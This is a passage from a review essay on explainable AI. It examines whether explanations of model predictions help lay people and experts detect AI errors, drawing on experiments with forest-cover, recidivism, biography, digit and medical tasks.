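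The cases in which participants had weak views directly support the conjecture. The six in which people agreed with the explanation show that having some reasons isn't enough, because a wrong prediction can come with reasons that people share. The last four are a problem for a simple version of the conjecture, since these participants saw that the model's reasons were bad but did not act on that judgment.

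Explanations can also weaken people's confidence in reasons they already have. One participant complained that highlighted words made them "think less". When the explanation showed similar cases, participants found it easier to look at the case itself first. They also learned from these examples, which can give people some of the reasons they lack. One person noticed that a biography mentioned the same organisation as a similar case, recognised that the organisation was connected with teaching, and changed their answer from psychologist to teacher.

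### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more broadly that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify whether the prediction is correct. They consider it much less important that the explanation accurately describe the model's reasoning.

Fok and Weld compare checking a model's answer against its explanation to computer science problems whose solutions can take extremely long to find but are quick to check. A highlighted path through a maze is quick to check, and so is a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that answers where Albert Einstein was born. Highlights in a film review don't make the model's classification easy to check in the same way. In their example, the reviewer praises the special effects before concluding that the film was terrible. A model that wrongly classifies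 the review as positive can highlight the praise, and the explanation will look convincing.

Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations did not let people verify the AI's prediction on 24 of them. The explanations did not clearly lead to complementary performance, where people and AI together outperform either one alone, on any of those 24. Three did show complementary performance, but they also showed it when people saw only the predictions and the model's confidence. On the remaining five tasks, the explanations did allow verification, and complementary performance followed on all five.

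The pattern is very consistent, perhaps because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification when the studies' results were already available. A fairer test would have people who had not seen the results classify the explanations. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard, and an explanation may help people somewhat without meeting it.

Both of Wang and Yin's tasks are among the 24 without verification, yet feature contribution did better on recidivism than on forest cover. Verifiability could explain this difference only if it is a matter of degree, as Fok and Weld believe, and they think it depends partly on the reader. To verify a prediction, they argue, people need to know enough about the task to recognise a correct solution. Even checking a path through a maze requires knowing that it may not cross a wall. Someone with views on crime may therefore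 be able to check a contribution chart about a defendant a little better than one about a forest patch, though not fully, because whether a person reoffends depends partly on events that no data set contains.

#### When bad reasons mislead experts too

Fok and Weld give two reasons why explanations rarely help people catch mistakes, and both apply to experts. A model may be wrong for a plausible reason, as with the film review, or right for an implausible one. In the invented example, the forester accepts 8 of the 20 wrong predictions because their explanations seem plausible, and rejects 8 right predictions because their explanations seem implausible. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues note in *Imperfections of XAI* that researchers have studied incorrect advice but neglected the effects of incorrect explanations.

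Noticing that an explanation is bad also doesn't tell a person the right answer. A forester who rejects "spruce or fir" has answered a yes-or-no question, but if they had to name the species, they would have to start from scratch. A lay reader who was rightly suspicious would have no other answer to give. The yes-or-no format therefore makes it easier to override a prediction correctly, as it did for Wang and Yin's participants in the forest task.

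Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of overreliance, which depends on whether a prediction turns out to be right. A person can't know this in advance, and two identical loan applications can have different outcomes. They propose calling reliance appropriate when people follow the judgment they should expect to be better, their own or the AI's. By this standard, the lay reader who accepts all 100 forest predictions relies on the model appropriately, although the usual measure would show 100 percent overreliance. Some of the overreliance that researchers observe among lay people may be a sensible response to not knowing the subject, but it is still a problem for anyone who wants a human to catch the model's mistakes.

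### Easy and hard decisions

If people need their own reasons to check a model's, explanations should help most on cases where people have a clear view. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 people who guessed professions from biographies, again choosing from five options. All participants saw a model's predictions, and about half also saw LIME highlights, which marked the words that counted most for and against each prediction.

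The researchers first had participants judge some biographies without AI, and used their answers to measure difficulty. For each biography $T$, let $a_T$ be the share of people who chose the most popular answer. The difficulty score is

$$D_T = 1 - \frac{a_T - 0.2}{0.8}$$

The 0.2 is there because the most popular of five answers must get at least a fifth of the votes. The score is 0 if everyone agrees, 0.5 if 60 percent choose the same answer, and 1 if the answers are spread evenly.

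Zhang and colleagues looked at 14 biographies that the model had classified wrongly, with scores from 0.10 to 0.66. Each participant saw five of them with AI support, mixed with 14 the model got right. On easy biographies, people who saw explanations were less likely to accept the wrong prediction. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and it seemed to reverse on the hardest biographies.

In the study's statistical model, the odds of accepting a wrong prediction were roughly $2.99 \times 0.11^{D}$ times as high for people without explanations as for people with them, where $D$ is the biography's difficulty. This assumes the reading of the estimates that matches the graph. The ratio is 2.4 on the easiest biography, 1 at a difficulty of about 0.5, and 0.7 on the hardest biography, where people with explanations were more likely to accept the mistake.

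These estimates are uncertain. The change with difficulty was statistically significant for accepting wrong predictions ($p = 0.039$) but not for choosing the correct profession ($p = 0.118$). Zhang and colleagues also grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard, and measured how much more often people gave the model's wrong answer than they did without AI. This increase did not differ significantly between people with and without explanations in any of the groups. Even on easy biographies, people with explanations gave the model's wrong answer more often than they would have on their own.

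The study also provides little evidence about whether explanations improve people's judgment overall. The researchers did not analyse the correct predictions, so the explanations might have made people reject more of those too. And they picked only mistakes that most people in a preliminary study had avoided when working alone. When a model makes a mistake that people would also make, comparing its reasons with one's own is unlikely to help.

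#### Difficulty is not the same as missing expertise

The difficulty score is based on how much people agree, regardless of whether they are correct. A biography counts as easy if nearly everyone gives the same wrong answer. This partly fits the own-rationale conjecture, because people who are confidently wrong still have reasons to compare with the model's. But the score can also be high when everyone has reasons. If half the participants are sure that someone is a physician and the other half are sure they are a surgeon, the score is 0.625.

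A decision can also be hard for people who know the subject well. Two foresters may disagree about the same patch near the altitude where spruce gives way to another tree. Other decisions are easy for almost anyone, such as classifying a primary school teacher's biography. Zhang and colleagues draw this distinction between difficulty and expertise when discussing Wang and Yin's experiments, which compared tasks that people knew more and less about and so provide no direct evidence about difficulty. The participants in Zhang and colleagues' study all had degrees and could read the biographies without trouble, so its results provide no direct evidence about people who lack domain expertise.

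In both situations, the reader has no firm answer to use as a reference. If this is why explanations fail, they should fail to help experts on hard cases much as they fail to help lay people on ordinary ones, and training lay people should help only with the cases it makes clear to them. In *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts*, people were uncertain about unfamiliar material, which suggests that a lack of knowledge does at least remove this reference.

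The conjecture also has difficulty accounting for who benefits from explanations. People who already know the answer can check the prediction without an explanation, as *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found for people who were familiar with a problem. Explanations should therefore be most useful to people who don't know the answer but can recognise a bad reason for it. Yet in the same study, people who could not solve a problem at all did better with explanations than with the AI's solution alone. A language model wrote those explanations, which could include facts about the problem and steps for solving it. A chart of feature contributions contains neither.

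## Experiments that change how much people know

Other researchers have held more factors constant than Wang and Yin did in their comparison of two tasks. Some showed the same people both familiar and unfamiliar material, some taught participants a subject, and some gave experts and lay people the same cases.

What one would like to know is how much more an explanation helps people who know the subject than people who don't:

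$$\Delta = \bigl(Y_{\text{knows},\,\text{expl}} - Y_{\text{knows},\,\text{pred}}\bigr) - \bigl(Y_{\text{lay},\,\text{expl}} - Y_{\text{lay},\,\text{pred}}\bigr)$$

$Y$ is an outcome, such as the share of the model's mistakes that people reject. "Expl" means that people saw an explanation, and "pred" means that they saw only the prediction. Estimating $\Delta$ requires four groups. Wang and Yin had all four, but on two different tasks. Most of the experiments below vary knowledge more cleanly but have no group that saw only the prediction, so they can show that knowledge affects how people judge a prediction and its explanation, but not whether the explanation helped.

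### Digits that people can and can't read

In *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts*, Ford and Keane showed 96 native English speakers two sets of handwritten digits, one in ordinary numerals and one in the numerals of Kannada, an Indian language that the researchers assumed participants could not read. For each digit, participants saw the label a neural network had given it, with three similar digits from the training data as an explanation. They then rated from 1 to 5 whether the label was correct and how helpful the explanation was. Everyone judged 21 digits from each set, and the network had mislabelled 9 of the 21 in each set.

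The method finds these nearest-neighbour explanations using weights from inside the network, so it isn't strictly model-agnostic. That probably mattered little to participants, who saw only the three neighbours.

The same people judged both sets, so differences between participants in memory or in enjoyment of hard thinking can't explain the results. The researchers first showed participants a typical image of each digit with its label, so they had some knowledge to start with.

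| | Ordinary digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels recognised as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Average time on a correct label | 11.5 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Average time on a wrong label | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |
| Helpfulness of explanations for correct labels | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Helpfulness of explanations for wrong labels | 3.5 | 3.7 |

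The percentages cover only 1,097 of the 1,152 ratings of correct Kannada labels, so they seem to leave out ratings at the midpoint of the scale. If they do, people who either accepted or rejected a wrong Kannada label accepted it more than half the time.

The network was right about 96 percent of the time, but the researchers included extra mistakes in the experiment. At that accuracy, overriding the network improves on accepting every label only if people reject wrong labels at least 24 times as readily as correct ones. On Kannada digits, participants rejected 43 percent of wrong labels and 10 percent of correct ones, a ratio of about 4. At those rates, they would judge 88 percent of the network's normal output correctly, compared with 96 percent for someone who accepted every label. On ordinary digits, they would judge 99 percent correctly.

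Participants spent as long on wrong labels for Kannada digits as on wrong labels for familiar ones, but still missed most of the Kannada errors. This counts against the idea that people skim unfamiliar explanations. Ford and Keane suggest instead that participants didn't know how much a Kannada digit can vary. Someone who reads English knows that a 2 can have a loop at the bottom, but not which loops a Kannada 3 can have.

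The helpfulness ratings are a poor measure of whether the examples helped. People rated the examples most helpful for correctly classified ordinary digits, where they hardly needed help. Ford and Keane suspect that an explanation seems helpful when the label is easy to confirm.

They also conclude that the examples did not help people notice mistakes in the unfamiliar digits. The experiment can't show this, because everyone saw examples. The examples might even have done harm, since in earlier work by Kenny and colleagues, which used only ordinary digits, people who saw such examples rated the network's mistakes as less incorrect than people who saw none did.

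### The same numbers with different names

Kannada digits differ from ordinary digits in shape as well as familiarity. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) kept the cases the same and changed only what the numbers stood for.

One app predicted whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving, using their weight, gender, units of alcohol, time spent drinking and whether they had eaten. The other app predicted whether a chemical was safe to handle, using its pH, exposure duration and three other technical measures. The researchers took the alcohol cases from a standard formula for blood alcohol and turned them into chemicals by relabelling the features, so that 8 units of alcohol became a pH of 8.

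Participants saw 16 cases, each with the app's decision and a one-sentence explanation, and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then saw 16 new cases without decisions or explanations. In one experiment, 177 people predicted what the app would decide. In another, 173 people imagined that the details were their own and decided whether to drive, or whether to handle the chemical.

Half of the participants got counterfactual explanations, for example, that a person would have been over the limit if they had drunk more. The other half got causal explanations, for example, that the person was under the limit because they had drunk little. The researchers wrote these sentences themselves, though a model-agnostic method could produce something similar. Unlike the counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues, the counterfactual explanations here left out how much more the person would have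 had to drink.

In two further experiments, with 184 and 186 people, the researchers reversed all of the app's decisions and explanations. For example, the alcohol app might classify someone as over the limit because they had drunk little. In all four experiments, the researchers counted an answer as accurate if it matched the app's, even when the app was wrong, and guessing would match it half the time.

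| Answers that matched the app | Alcohol | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the normal app | 66% | 56% |
| Predicting the reversed app | 42% | 52% |
| Own decisions, normal app | 63% | 57% |
| Own decisions, reversed app | 43% | 53% |

A rough calculation can separate what people learned from the 16 cases from what they already believed. Let $L$ be the percentage points that people gain by learning the app's pattern. Let $P$ be the points that they gain from prior beliefs when the app agrees with those beliefs, and lose when it contradicts them. Then

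$$A_{\text{normal}} = 50 + L + P, \qquad A_{\text{reversed}} = 50 + L - P$$

For predictions, this gives $L = 4$ and $P = 12$ for alcohol, and $L = 4$ and $P = 2$ for chemicals. People's own decisions show a similar pattern, with $L = 3$ and $P = 10$ for alcohol, and $L = 5$ and $P = 2$ for chemicals. On these figures, people learned equally little about both apps, and the advantage of familiarity came from what they already knew.

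The calculation assumes that people learn a pattern as easily when it contradicts their beliefs as when it confirms them, which may be false. It also compares different groups of people, whose average age was 25 in the experiment on predicting the normal app and 39 in the one on the reversed app. The chemicals were also not entirely unfamiliar, since reversing the app should have made no difference if people had no beliefs about them. The small value of $P$ may come from a reasonable hunch that longer exposure is more dangerous.

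People rated explanations as somewhat more helpful for alcohol than for chemicals when the app was normal, but much less helpful for alcohol when it was reversed. Familiarity accounted for about 34 and 40 percent of the variation in ratings in the two experiments with the reversed app, up from 8 and 3.5 percent with the normal one. People who know what alcohol does can tell when an explanation gets it backwards, but they can't easily tell when an explanation about pH is backwards.

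Participants were more confident about alcohol in all four experiments, even where they matched the app less than half the time. Celar and Byrne think participants were confident in their own knowledge of the subject rather than in their understanding of the app.

The type of explanation mattered less. Counterfactuals led to slightly more accurate decisions than causal explanations when people decided for themselves and the app was normal, but not when they predicted the app's decisions. This did not depend significantly on familiarity in either experiment. Everyone received an explanation, so the experiments can't show how much either type helped.

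*The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* reports a 2022 study in which lay people read explanations from an app that suggests possible causes of symptoms. They understood a counterfactual slightly better when it concerned migraine than when it concerned temporal arteritis, a less familiar disease of the arteries in the head. The counterfactual for temporal arteritis was that the app would have suggested migraine if the person had no pain in the scalp and jaw. The researchers suspect that readers still wondered why the pain couldn't mean something else, such as a stroke. A counterfactual rules out one alternative, and a reader who doesn't know the subject can't tell whether that alternative was the important one to rule out.

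### Teaching people about butterflies

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, 22 computer science students and 22 doctors judged image-recognition models on three tasks. This is the study by Han and colleagues cited earlier as evidence that experts compare a model's reasons with their own.

| Task | Students | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Male or female monarch butterfly | Had a lesson | Had no lesson |
| Monarch or viceroy butterfly | Had a lesson | Had a lesson |
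| Pneumonia or collapsed lung on an X-ray | Had no lesson | Knew from medical school |

In one of the short lessons, participants learned that male monarch butterflies have thin veins and black spots on their hindwings, while females have thick veins and no spots. For each image, participants gave their own answer, saw an explanation of a model's prediction, and said how strongly they would recommend the model, which the researchers scored from −2 to 2. Each task had four images, with predictions supposedly from four different models, all with 97 percent accuracy.

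The explanation highlighted part of the image and gave a score for how faithfully it described the model. To compute such a score, one makes altered copies of the image, as LIME does, and counts how often the explanation's simple formula gives roughly the same output as the model:

$$F = \frac{\text{altered copies on which the formula and the model agree}}{\text{all altered copies}}$$

In this study, the researchers drew the highlights and made up the scores, which let them pair a sensible or irrelevant highlight with a very high score (such as 0.95) or a very low one (such as 0.05). A model-agnostic method such as LIME could supply both the highlights and the score.

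The table gives the increase in trust when the highlight was in a sensible place rather than an irrelevant one.

| | Students | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Butterfly sex, high score | 1.50 | −0.10 |
| Butterfly sex, low score | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| X-ray, high score | 0.23 | 1.81 |
| X-ray, low score | 0.00 | 1.11 |

Students responded to the location of the highlight on butterflies but not on X-rays, and doctors did the opposite. The researchers did not choose at random whom to teach, so the butterfly results alone could reflect some other difference between students and doctors. The reversal on X-rays makes that implausible. On the task where both groups had a lesson, both responded to the location of the highlight, by between 0.95 and 1.63 points.

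One student plainly stated the own-rationale conjecture when explaining why they relied on the score for X-rays: "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct".

The evidence is much weaker for the researchers' other conclusion, that lay people's trust depends on how faithful the explanation is. Of the four comparisons between high and low scores among lay participants, only the one for doctors looking at butterflies with irrelevant highlights was statistically significant after correcting for 36 tests. Computer science students, who might be expected to understand the score best, gave models with high scores only 0.32 and 0.09 points more trust when looking at X-rays. (The paper gives its corrected threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05 divided by 36 is about 0.0014, and its asterisks follow the larger figure.) The safer conclusion is that lay people ignored whether the highlight made sense.

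Knowledge did not make people's trust more accurate in every respect. People who knew the subject trusted a model more when its highlight was sensible, even if a score of 0.05 showed that the highlight reflected almost nothing of how the model worked. The study measured only trust and never required participants to catch a wrong prediction, so its results can't show whether the lesson would have improved their decisions.

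### Supplying reasons during the task

Researchers can also give untrained people the missing knowledge on the screen. Dikmen and Burns did this in a 2022 study, summarised by Ford and Keane, on loans between private individuals. The participants, all non-experts, chose investments with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. One group also received information about why each factor matters to the decision. For the forest patch, the equivalent would be a note beside the elevation bar explaining that spruce and fir tolerate cold better than most trees.

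People who got this information made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the AI's advice, and reported less trust in it. The design is useful because both groups had the same task and the same kind of AI, and neither started with any expertise. It also helps distinguish between the conjectures. Extra information takes more effort to read and gives people more to remember, so it should have made things worse if effort or memory were the main obstacle.

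However, a note about why heavy debts are dangerous might reduce risky investments without helping people catch more of the AI's mistakes. It might make anyone more cautious, including about loans the AI was right to recommend. To tell the difference, one would need to know what share of the good recommendations people followed, and what share of the bad ones. Lower trust in the AI is ambiguous for the same reason.

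### Therapists, doctors and lay people

Experts know far more than a short lesson can teach, but they also differ from lay people in other ways. Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, compared seven therapists, who averaged 13 years' experience in stroke rehabilitation, with ten students who had none. Both groups watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink, and rated the quality of the movement.

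Participants first rated each video without help, then saw a neural network's rating with an explanation and gave a final answer. For eight videos, the explanation was a chart of the three features that SHAP ranked highest. For another eight, participants also read counterfactuals, such as how much less the elbow would have to bend for the network to give a lower score. Both methods are model-agnostic, so this study comes closer than most to what Wang and Yin tested. The network was wrong on five of the eight videos in each set.

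When the network was wrong, its advice made both therapists and lay people less accurate, but it harmed lay people's accuracy more. Lee and Chew measured accuracy with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is given here out of 100. With the SHAP chart, therapists lost 8.6 points and lay people lost 18.0. When they also saw counterfactuals, therapists lost 2.8 points and lay people lost 14.0.

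Lay people took care over their decisions, spending an average of 63 seconds on each with the chart and 80 seconds with the counterfactuals, compared with 49 and 70 seconds for therapists. Both groups said the counterfactuals took more effort than the chart, but both also overrelied less when using counterfactuals, accepting fewer wrong ratings.

The counts of accepted and rejected ratings are harder to reconcile with the own-rationale conjecture. Lee and Chew report these counts as shares of all decisions, but dividing them by the number of wrong or right ratings each group saw is more informative.

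| Change when counterfactuals were added | Therapists | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong ratings rejected | 11 more of 35 (31%) | 28 more of 50 (56%) |
| Right ratings accepted | 6 fewer of 21 (29%) | 4 fewer of 30 (13%) |

Therapists seem to have become more sceptical of both right and wrong ratings. Lay people became better at telling the two apart, which they should not have been able to do without reasons of their own. Yet their F1 loss shrank by only 4 points, which is hard to reconcile with rejecting 28 more mistakes. Perhaps they often replaced one wrong rating with another. With ten lay people and eight videos per condition, I would not rely much on either figure.

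The groups differed in more than their knowledge of rehabilitation. The lay people were all university students and reported more experience with recent technology (5.2 out of 7, against 3.9 for therapists). Everyone saw at least the SHAP chart, so the study can't show whether the chart was better than the network's rating alone.

Ford and Keane describe two other comparisons of experts and novices. Nourani, King and Ragan found that novices overestimated a system's accuracy even after seeing it make several mistakes, while experts who saw mistakes early trusted it less. Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf found that explanations raised experts' trust in a decision-support system but not non-experts' trust. This result suggests that the experts found something in the explanations that the non-experts could not use, though higher trust isn't necessarily an improvement.

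A much larger study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, did include people who saw only a prediction. In it, 623 lay people judged whether pictures of skin showed melanoma or a harmless mole. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), explanations written by a large language model improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4 percent when the AI was right, more than the other kinds of help. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 percent with these explanations and by 14.6 percent with the prediction alone. The explanations made people follow the AI more in both cases. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lay people found the explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

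The study's 153 primary care physicians were harder to mislead. The texts didn't make them significantly more or less accurate than the prediction alone did, but brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. Their medical knowledge may not be the reason, because TechFeed reports that they had a different task, distinguishing four conditions that included Lyme disease and a form of eczema. The comparison between the groups therefore has the same flaw as the one between recidivism and forest cover. The comparison among lay people is sound because the researchers assigned the kinds of help at random, though a written text differs from the four kinds of explanation that Wang and Yin tested.

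### When recidivism is the unfamiliar task

Predicting recidivism was the familiar task in Wang and Yin's experiments, but Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, treated it as harder for ordinary people than guessing professions from short biographies. They recruited 1,296 people for each of three data sets, two about defendants and one of biographies. Some participants saw a model's predictions with the important features highlighted. The highlights came from the coefficients of a linear model, so the method was not model-agnostic.

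People overrode wrong predictions more often when guessing professions from biographies than when predicting recidivism, partly because the profession task had five possible answers and the recidivism tasks had two. Someone guessing at random would reject 80 percent of wrong predictions about professions but only 50 percent of those about defendants.

A fairer measure is how much more often people agreed with the model's right predictions than with its wrong ones. On biographies, the difference was nearly 20 percentage points, and it was larger on biographies shorter than any in the training data. On defendants like those in the training data, people tended to agree slightly more often with wrong predictions. They did somewhat better on defendants younger than any in that data.

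People also did better on biographies without any help, once one allows for guessing. With $k$ equally common answers and accuracy $a$, skill above chance is

$$s = \frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

For biographies, an accuracy of 63.5 percent gives a score of 0.54. For the two recidivism data sets, accuracies of 60.9 and 60.0 percent give 0.22 and 0.20. So people who knew more about a subject were also better at spotting the model's mistakes in it. But the model was also more accurate on biographies (84 percent, against 68 and 66 percent). Nobody saw predictions without highlights, so the study can't show whether the highlights helped anyone.

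In Liu and colleagues' interviews with 15 other people, participants struggled with recidivism because real patterns in the data contradicted their beliefs about crime, not because they lacked reasons. One rejected a prediction because the model counted a drug offence as a sign that the defendant would break the terms of release, while the participant considered drug offences minor. Another couldn't see why a violent offence should count in a defendant's favour.

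This casts some doubt on what familiarity did for Wang and Yin's participants. If most people's opinions about crime poorly predict who reoffends, comparing a chart with those opinions would do little to expose the model's mistakes.

### Which conjectures the results favour

| Study | How knowledge varied | Conjecture it favours | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and Keane | Material, same people | No own rationale | Chunking of familiar shapes |
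| Celar and Byrne | Labels on the same cases | No own rationale | Effort of reading technical terms |
| *Is Ignorance Bliss?* | Lessons and medical training | No own rationale | Little else |
| Dikmen and Burns | Information on the screen | No own rationale | General caution about risk |
| Lee and Chew | Professional group | None clearly | All three conjectures, or other group differences |
| Skin images | Professional group | None clearly | Different tasks for the two groups |
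| Liu and colleagues | Task | No own rationale, weakly | Number of answers, accuracy of the model |

The butterfly and X-ray study is the hardest to explain by anything other than what participants knew. A single highlight takes almost no effort or memory to process, and the same people responded to its location only when they knew where it should be. The digit results are nearly as hard to explain otherwise, but Ford and Keane suggest that experts may group the variations of a familiar shape into a chunk, in which case the effect would depend on working memory as much as on reasons.

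With the two apps, people learned as much about chemicals as about alcohol, by a rough estimate. This counts against two possible explanations, that technical terms put people off reading about chemicals and that unfamiliar terms overloaded their memory. In the skin study, the appeal of vague texts fits a missing rationale, because a reader who doesn't know what melanoma looks like has no grounds for objecting. It fits the effort conjecture equally well, since accepting a plausible text is easier than checking it against the picture.

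These experiments give little support to the simplest form of the effort conjecture, that lay people skip explanations. Participants spent at least as long on unfamiliar digits as on familiar ones, and the students spent longer than the therapists on each video. None of the researchers measured working memory or varied the demands on it, which leaves that conjecture largely untested here.

Most of this evidence concerns whether people can recognise a bad reason or a wrong answer, so it doesn't explain why people understood Wang and Yin's forest model poorly. Only the experiments with the alcohol and chemical apps tested understanding, and people learned little about either app.

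A better test could start from the butterfly lesson. Researchers would choose at random which lay people to teach, have the model make some mistakes, and show half of each group only the model's predictions. That would give all four groups needed to estimate $\Delta$, on one task and with one model.

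## Other accounts of the same failure

Under the three conjectures, explanations fail because readers don't know the subject, so unfamiliar charts take more effort to read, the charts overload memory, or readers have no reasons of their own to compare with the model's. Other researchers attribute the failure to inattention, misplaced confidence or the explanation itself, which can also be problems for readers who know the subject. Each of these accounts therefore has to explain why explanations did better on recidivism than on forest cover in Wang and Yin's experiments.

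### People may not engage with explanations

Perhaps people rarely think about individual explanations, whatever the subject. They may form a general impression of the AI, such as "it's usually right", and act on that. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that "cognitive forcing functions", which make people stop and think, can reduce overreliance. One example is asking for a person's own answer before showing the AI's.

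This account resembles the effort conjecture, but the two predict different results for a chart in familiar terms. The chart should do better if people skip an explanation because unfamiliar terms make it tiring, but not if they don't engage with explanations at all.

Some people may avoid explanations deliberately. The Harvard Business School AI Institute discusses "explanation avoidance" in connection with a 2025 working paper by Alex Chan, and warns that organisations could offer explanations that go unused.

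Wang and Yin's procedure already included a forcing function, since participants answered before they saw the prediction. This made them think about the case, but they could still ignore the explanation. If people generally failed to engage with explanations, however, the explanations should have failed on the recidivism task too. Feature contribution did fairly well there, so at least some participants must have read the charts. Lack of engagement can explain the difference between tasks only if people engage less when they don't know the subject, which is the effort conjecture again.

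### The presence of an explanation as a sign of competence

People may notice that the AI has given an explanation and conclude that it is competent, without taking in the content. They would then accept more predictions, both right and wrong, but would not get better at telling them apart, which fits the failure on forest cover.

One way to test this is to show people explanations with no content. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Some participants saw heatmaps of the words LIME highlighted. Others saw two similar reviews, or heatmaps of random words.

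| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LIME heatmap | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Similar reviews | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Random heatmap | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

Random highlights contain no information about the review or the model, yet they produced 70 percent of the gain that real ones did. The intervals overlap, so the real highlights may not have been better. People may have trusted the AI more because it seemed to have reasons. But any highlights could also have made them read the review more closely, so the result doesn't prove that they took the highlights as a sign of the AI's competence.

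People might take fluent text as a stronger sign than a heatmap that an AI is reliable. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2 percent of an AI's mistakes when it explained itself in prose, and 37.5 percent when it gave only a confidence score. The first version of their paper called this a "Persuasion Paradox". The revised version dropped the word "persuasion" and reported that the differences between the four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that fluent prose can mislead people.

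Other results count against this account. In the maze experiments, people who got written directions accepted no more wrong suggestions than people who got no explanation. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison and colleagues had 136 people identify birds with help from an AI whose explanations sounded either confident ("definitely", "clearly") or tentative ("might be", "appears to be"). The wording made no significant difference to how much people followed the AI, though confident wording should have made them follow it more if they judge an AI's competence by how it presents its reasons.

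A sign of competence probably matters most to people who have no better evidence. Someone who knows nothing about forests may only be able to notice that there is a chart, while someone with views about crime can disagree with what a chart shows about a defendant. If so, this account could explain the contrast between the two tasks, but it would rely on the same lack of knowledge as the own-rationale conjecture.

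### Misreading explanations with confidence

People may also read explanations, misunderstand them, and feel sure they have understood. Psychologists have found that people often believe they know how something works, such as a bicycle, until they have to explain it. They call this the illusion of explanatory depth.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in 107 online participants acting as private lenders. Participants first saw 16 loan requests with an AI's estimate of each borrower's default risk, and tried to work out how the AI made its estimates. They then explored a version that used red and blue shading to show how much each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the estimate, according to SHAP. Next they described in writing how the AI worked and answered eight questions about what it would predict. After each stage,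 they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

| Stage | Average rating of own understanding |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions alone | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After describing how the AI works | 4.61 |
| After answering the test questions | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

Participants answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, while guessing would have given 1.86. Corrected for guessing, their score was

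$$\frac{2.66 - 1.86}{8 - 1.86} = 0.13$$

on a scale where 1 means that every answer was right. They had learned little, but taking the test did not make them realise this. Their ratings fell only when they saw how they had done. By the end, 72 percent rated their understanding lower than they had just after exploring the explanations.

The test was fairly strict, because six of the questions required people to place the AI's estimate within a range of about 20 percentage points. Everyone had also seen the explanations before the test, so the scores don't show whether the explanations helped.

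Another 40 people did much the same tasks while a moderator watched by video. They explored the explanations for an average of 9.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 minutes for the online group, but understood the AI hardly any better, answering only 2.85 questions correctly on average. This weakens the idea that people fail because they don't engage. The comparison is loose, though, because the 40 came from a university mailing list and differed from the online group in other ways.

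In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) studied what people wrongly read into explanations. They showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for health predictions, such as a person's risk of diabetes. For each kind, participants judged one statement about something the explanation showed and one about something it left open.

| Explanation | Understood what it showed |
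|---|---|
| Chart of how two features change the prediction | 85% |
| Feature importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| Structure of the model | 50% |

Far fewer people recognised what the explanations did not show. They did best with counterfactuals, where 39 percent saw that the explanation did not show how important the listed features were. With feature importance, many people misread a chart about the whole model as showing how each feature had affected one person's prediction. Those who made this mistake were more confident in their answers than those who avoided it.

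On the forest task, someone making the same mistake would see that elevation accounts for 70 percent of the total importance and wrongly take the chart to show that 3,100 metres had pushed this patch strongly towards spruce.

Xuan and colleagues used simple models and explanations that described them accurately, so faulty explanations can't be to blame. But some participants may have assumed that a survey question must have an answer somewhere on the page, which would make them look worse at reading explanations than they are.

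Misreading can explain why explanations often failed to improve people's understanding of the forest model, which the own-rationale conjecture cannot. But people also misread explanations about familiar subjects, such as loans and diabetes. Knowing how AI works may not prevent misreading either. Chromik and colleagues cite research by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists took explanation charts at face value.

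If people misread charts on every subject, misreading alone can't explain why explanations did better on recidivism. But knowledge of the subject might help people correct their misreadings. Most people would look again if they thought a chart showed that a long criminal record makes reoffending less likely, but few would if they got the effect of elevation backwards.

### When the explanation itself is wrong

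Morrison and colleagues designed the bird experiment to study cases where an accurate prediction comes with a bad explanation. Each participant named 12 birds, first alone and then with the help of an AI that was right about six of them. The researchers used an identification test to sort participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84 percent on it, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39 percent.

Some participants were given a written description of the bird's features as an explanation, and others were given the three most similar photographs from the AI's training data. The researchers counted the photographs as a correct explanation if they showed the species the AI had named, and as an incorrect one if they mostly showed other species.

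| Accuracy of non-experts with the AI | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 49% | 37% |
| Written description | 49% | 43% |

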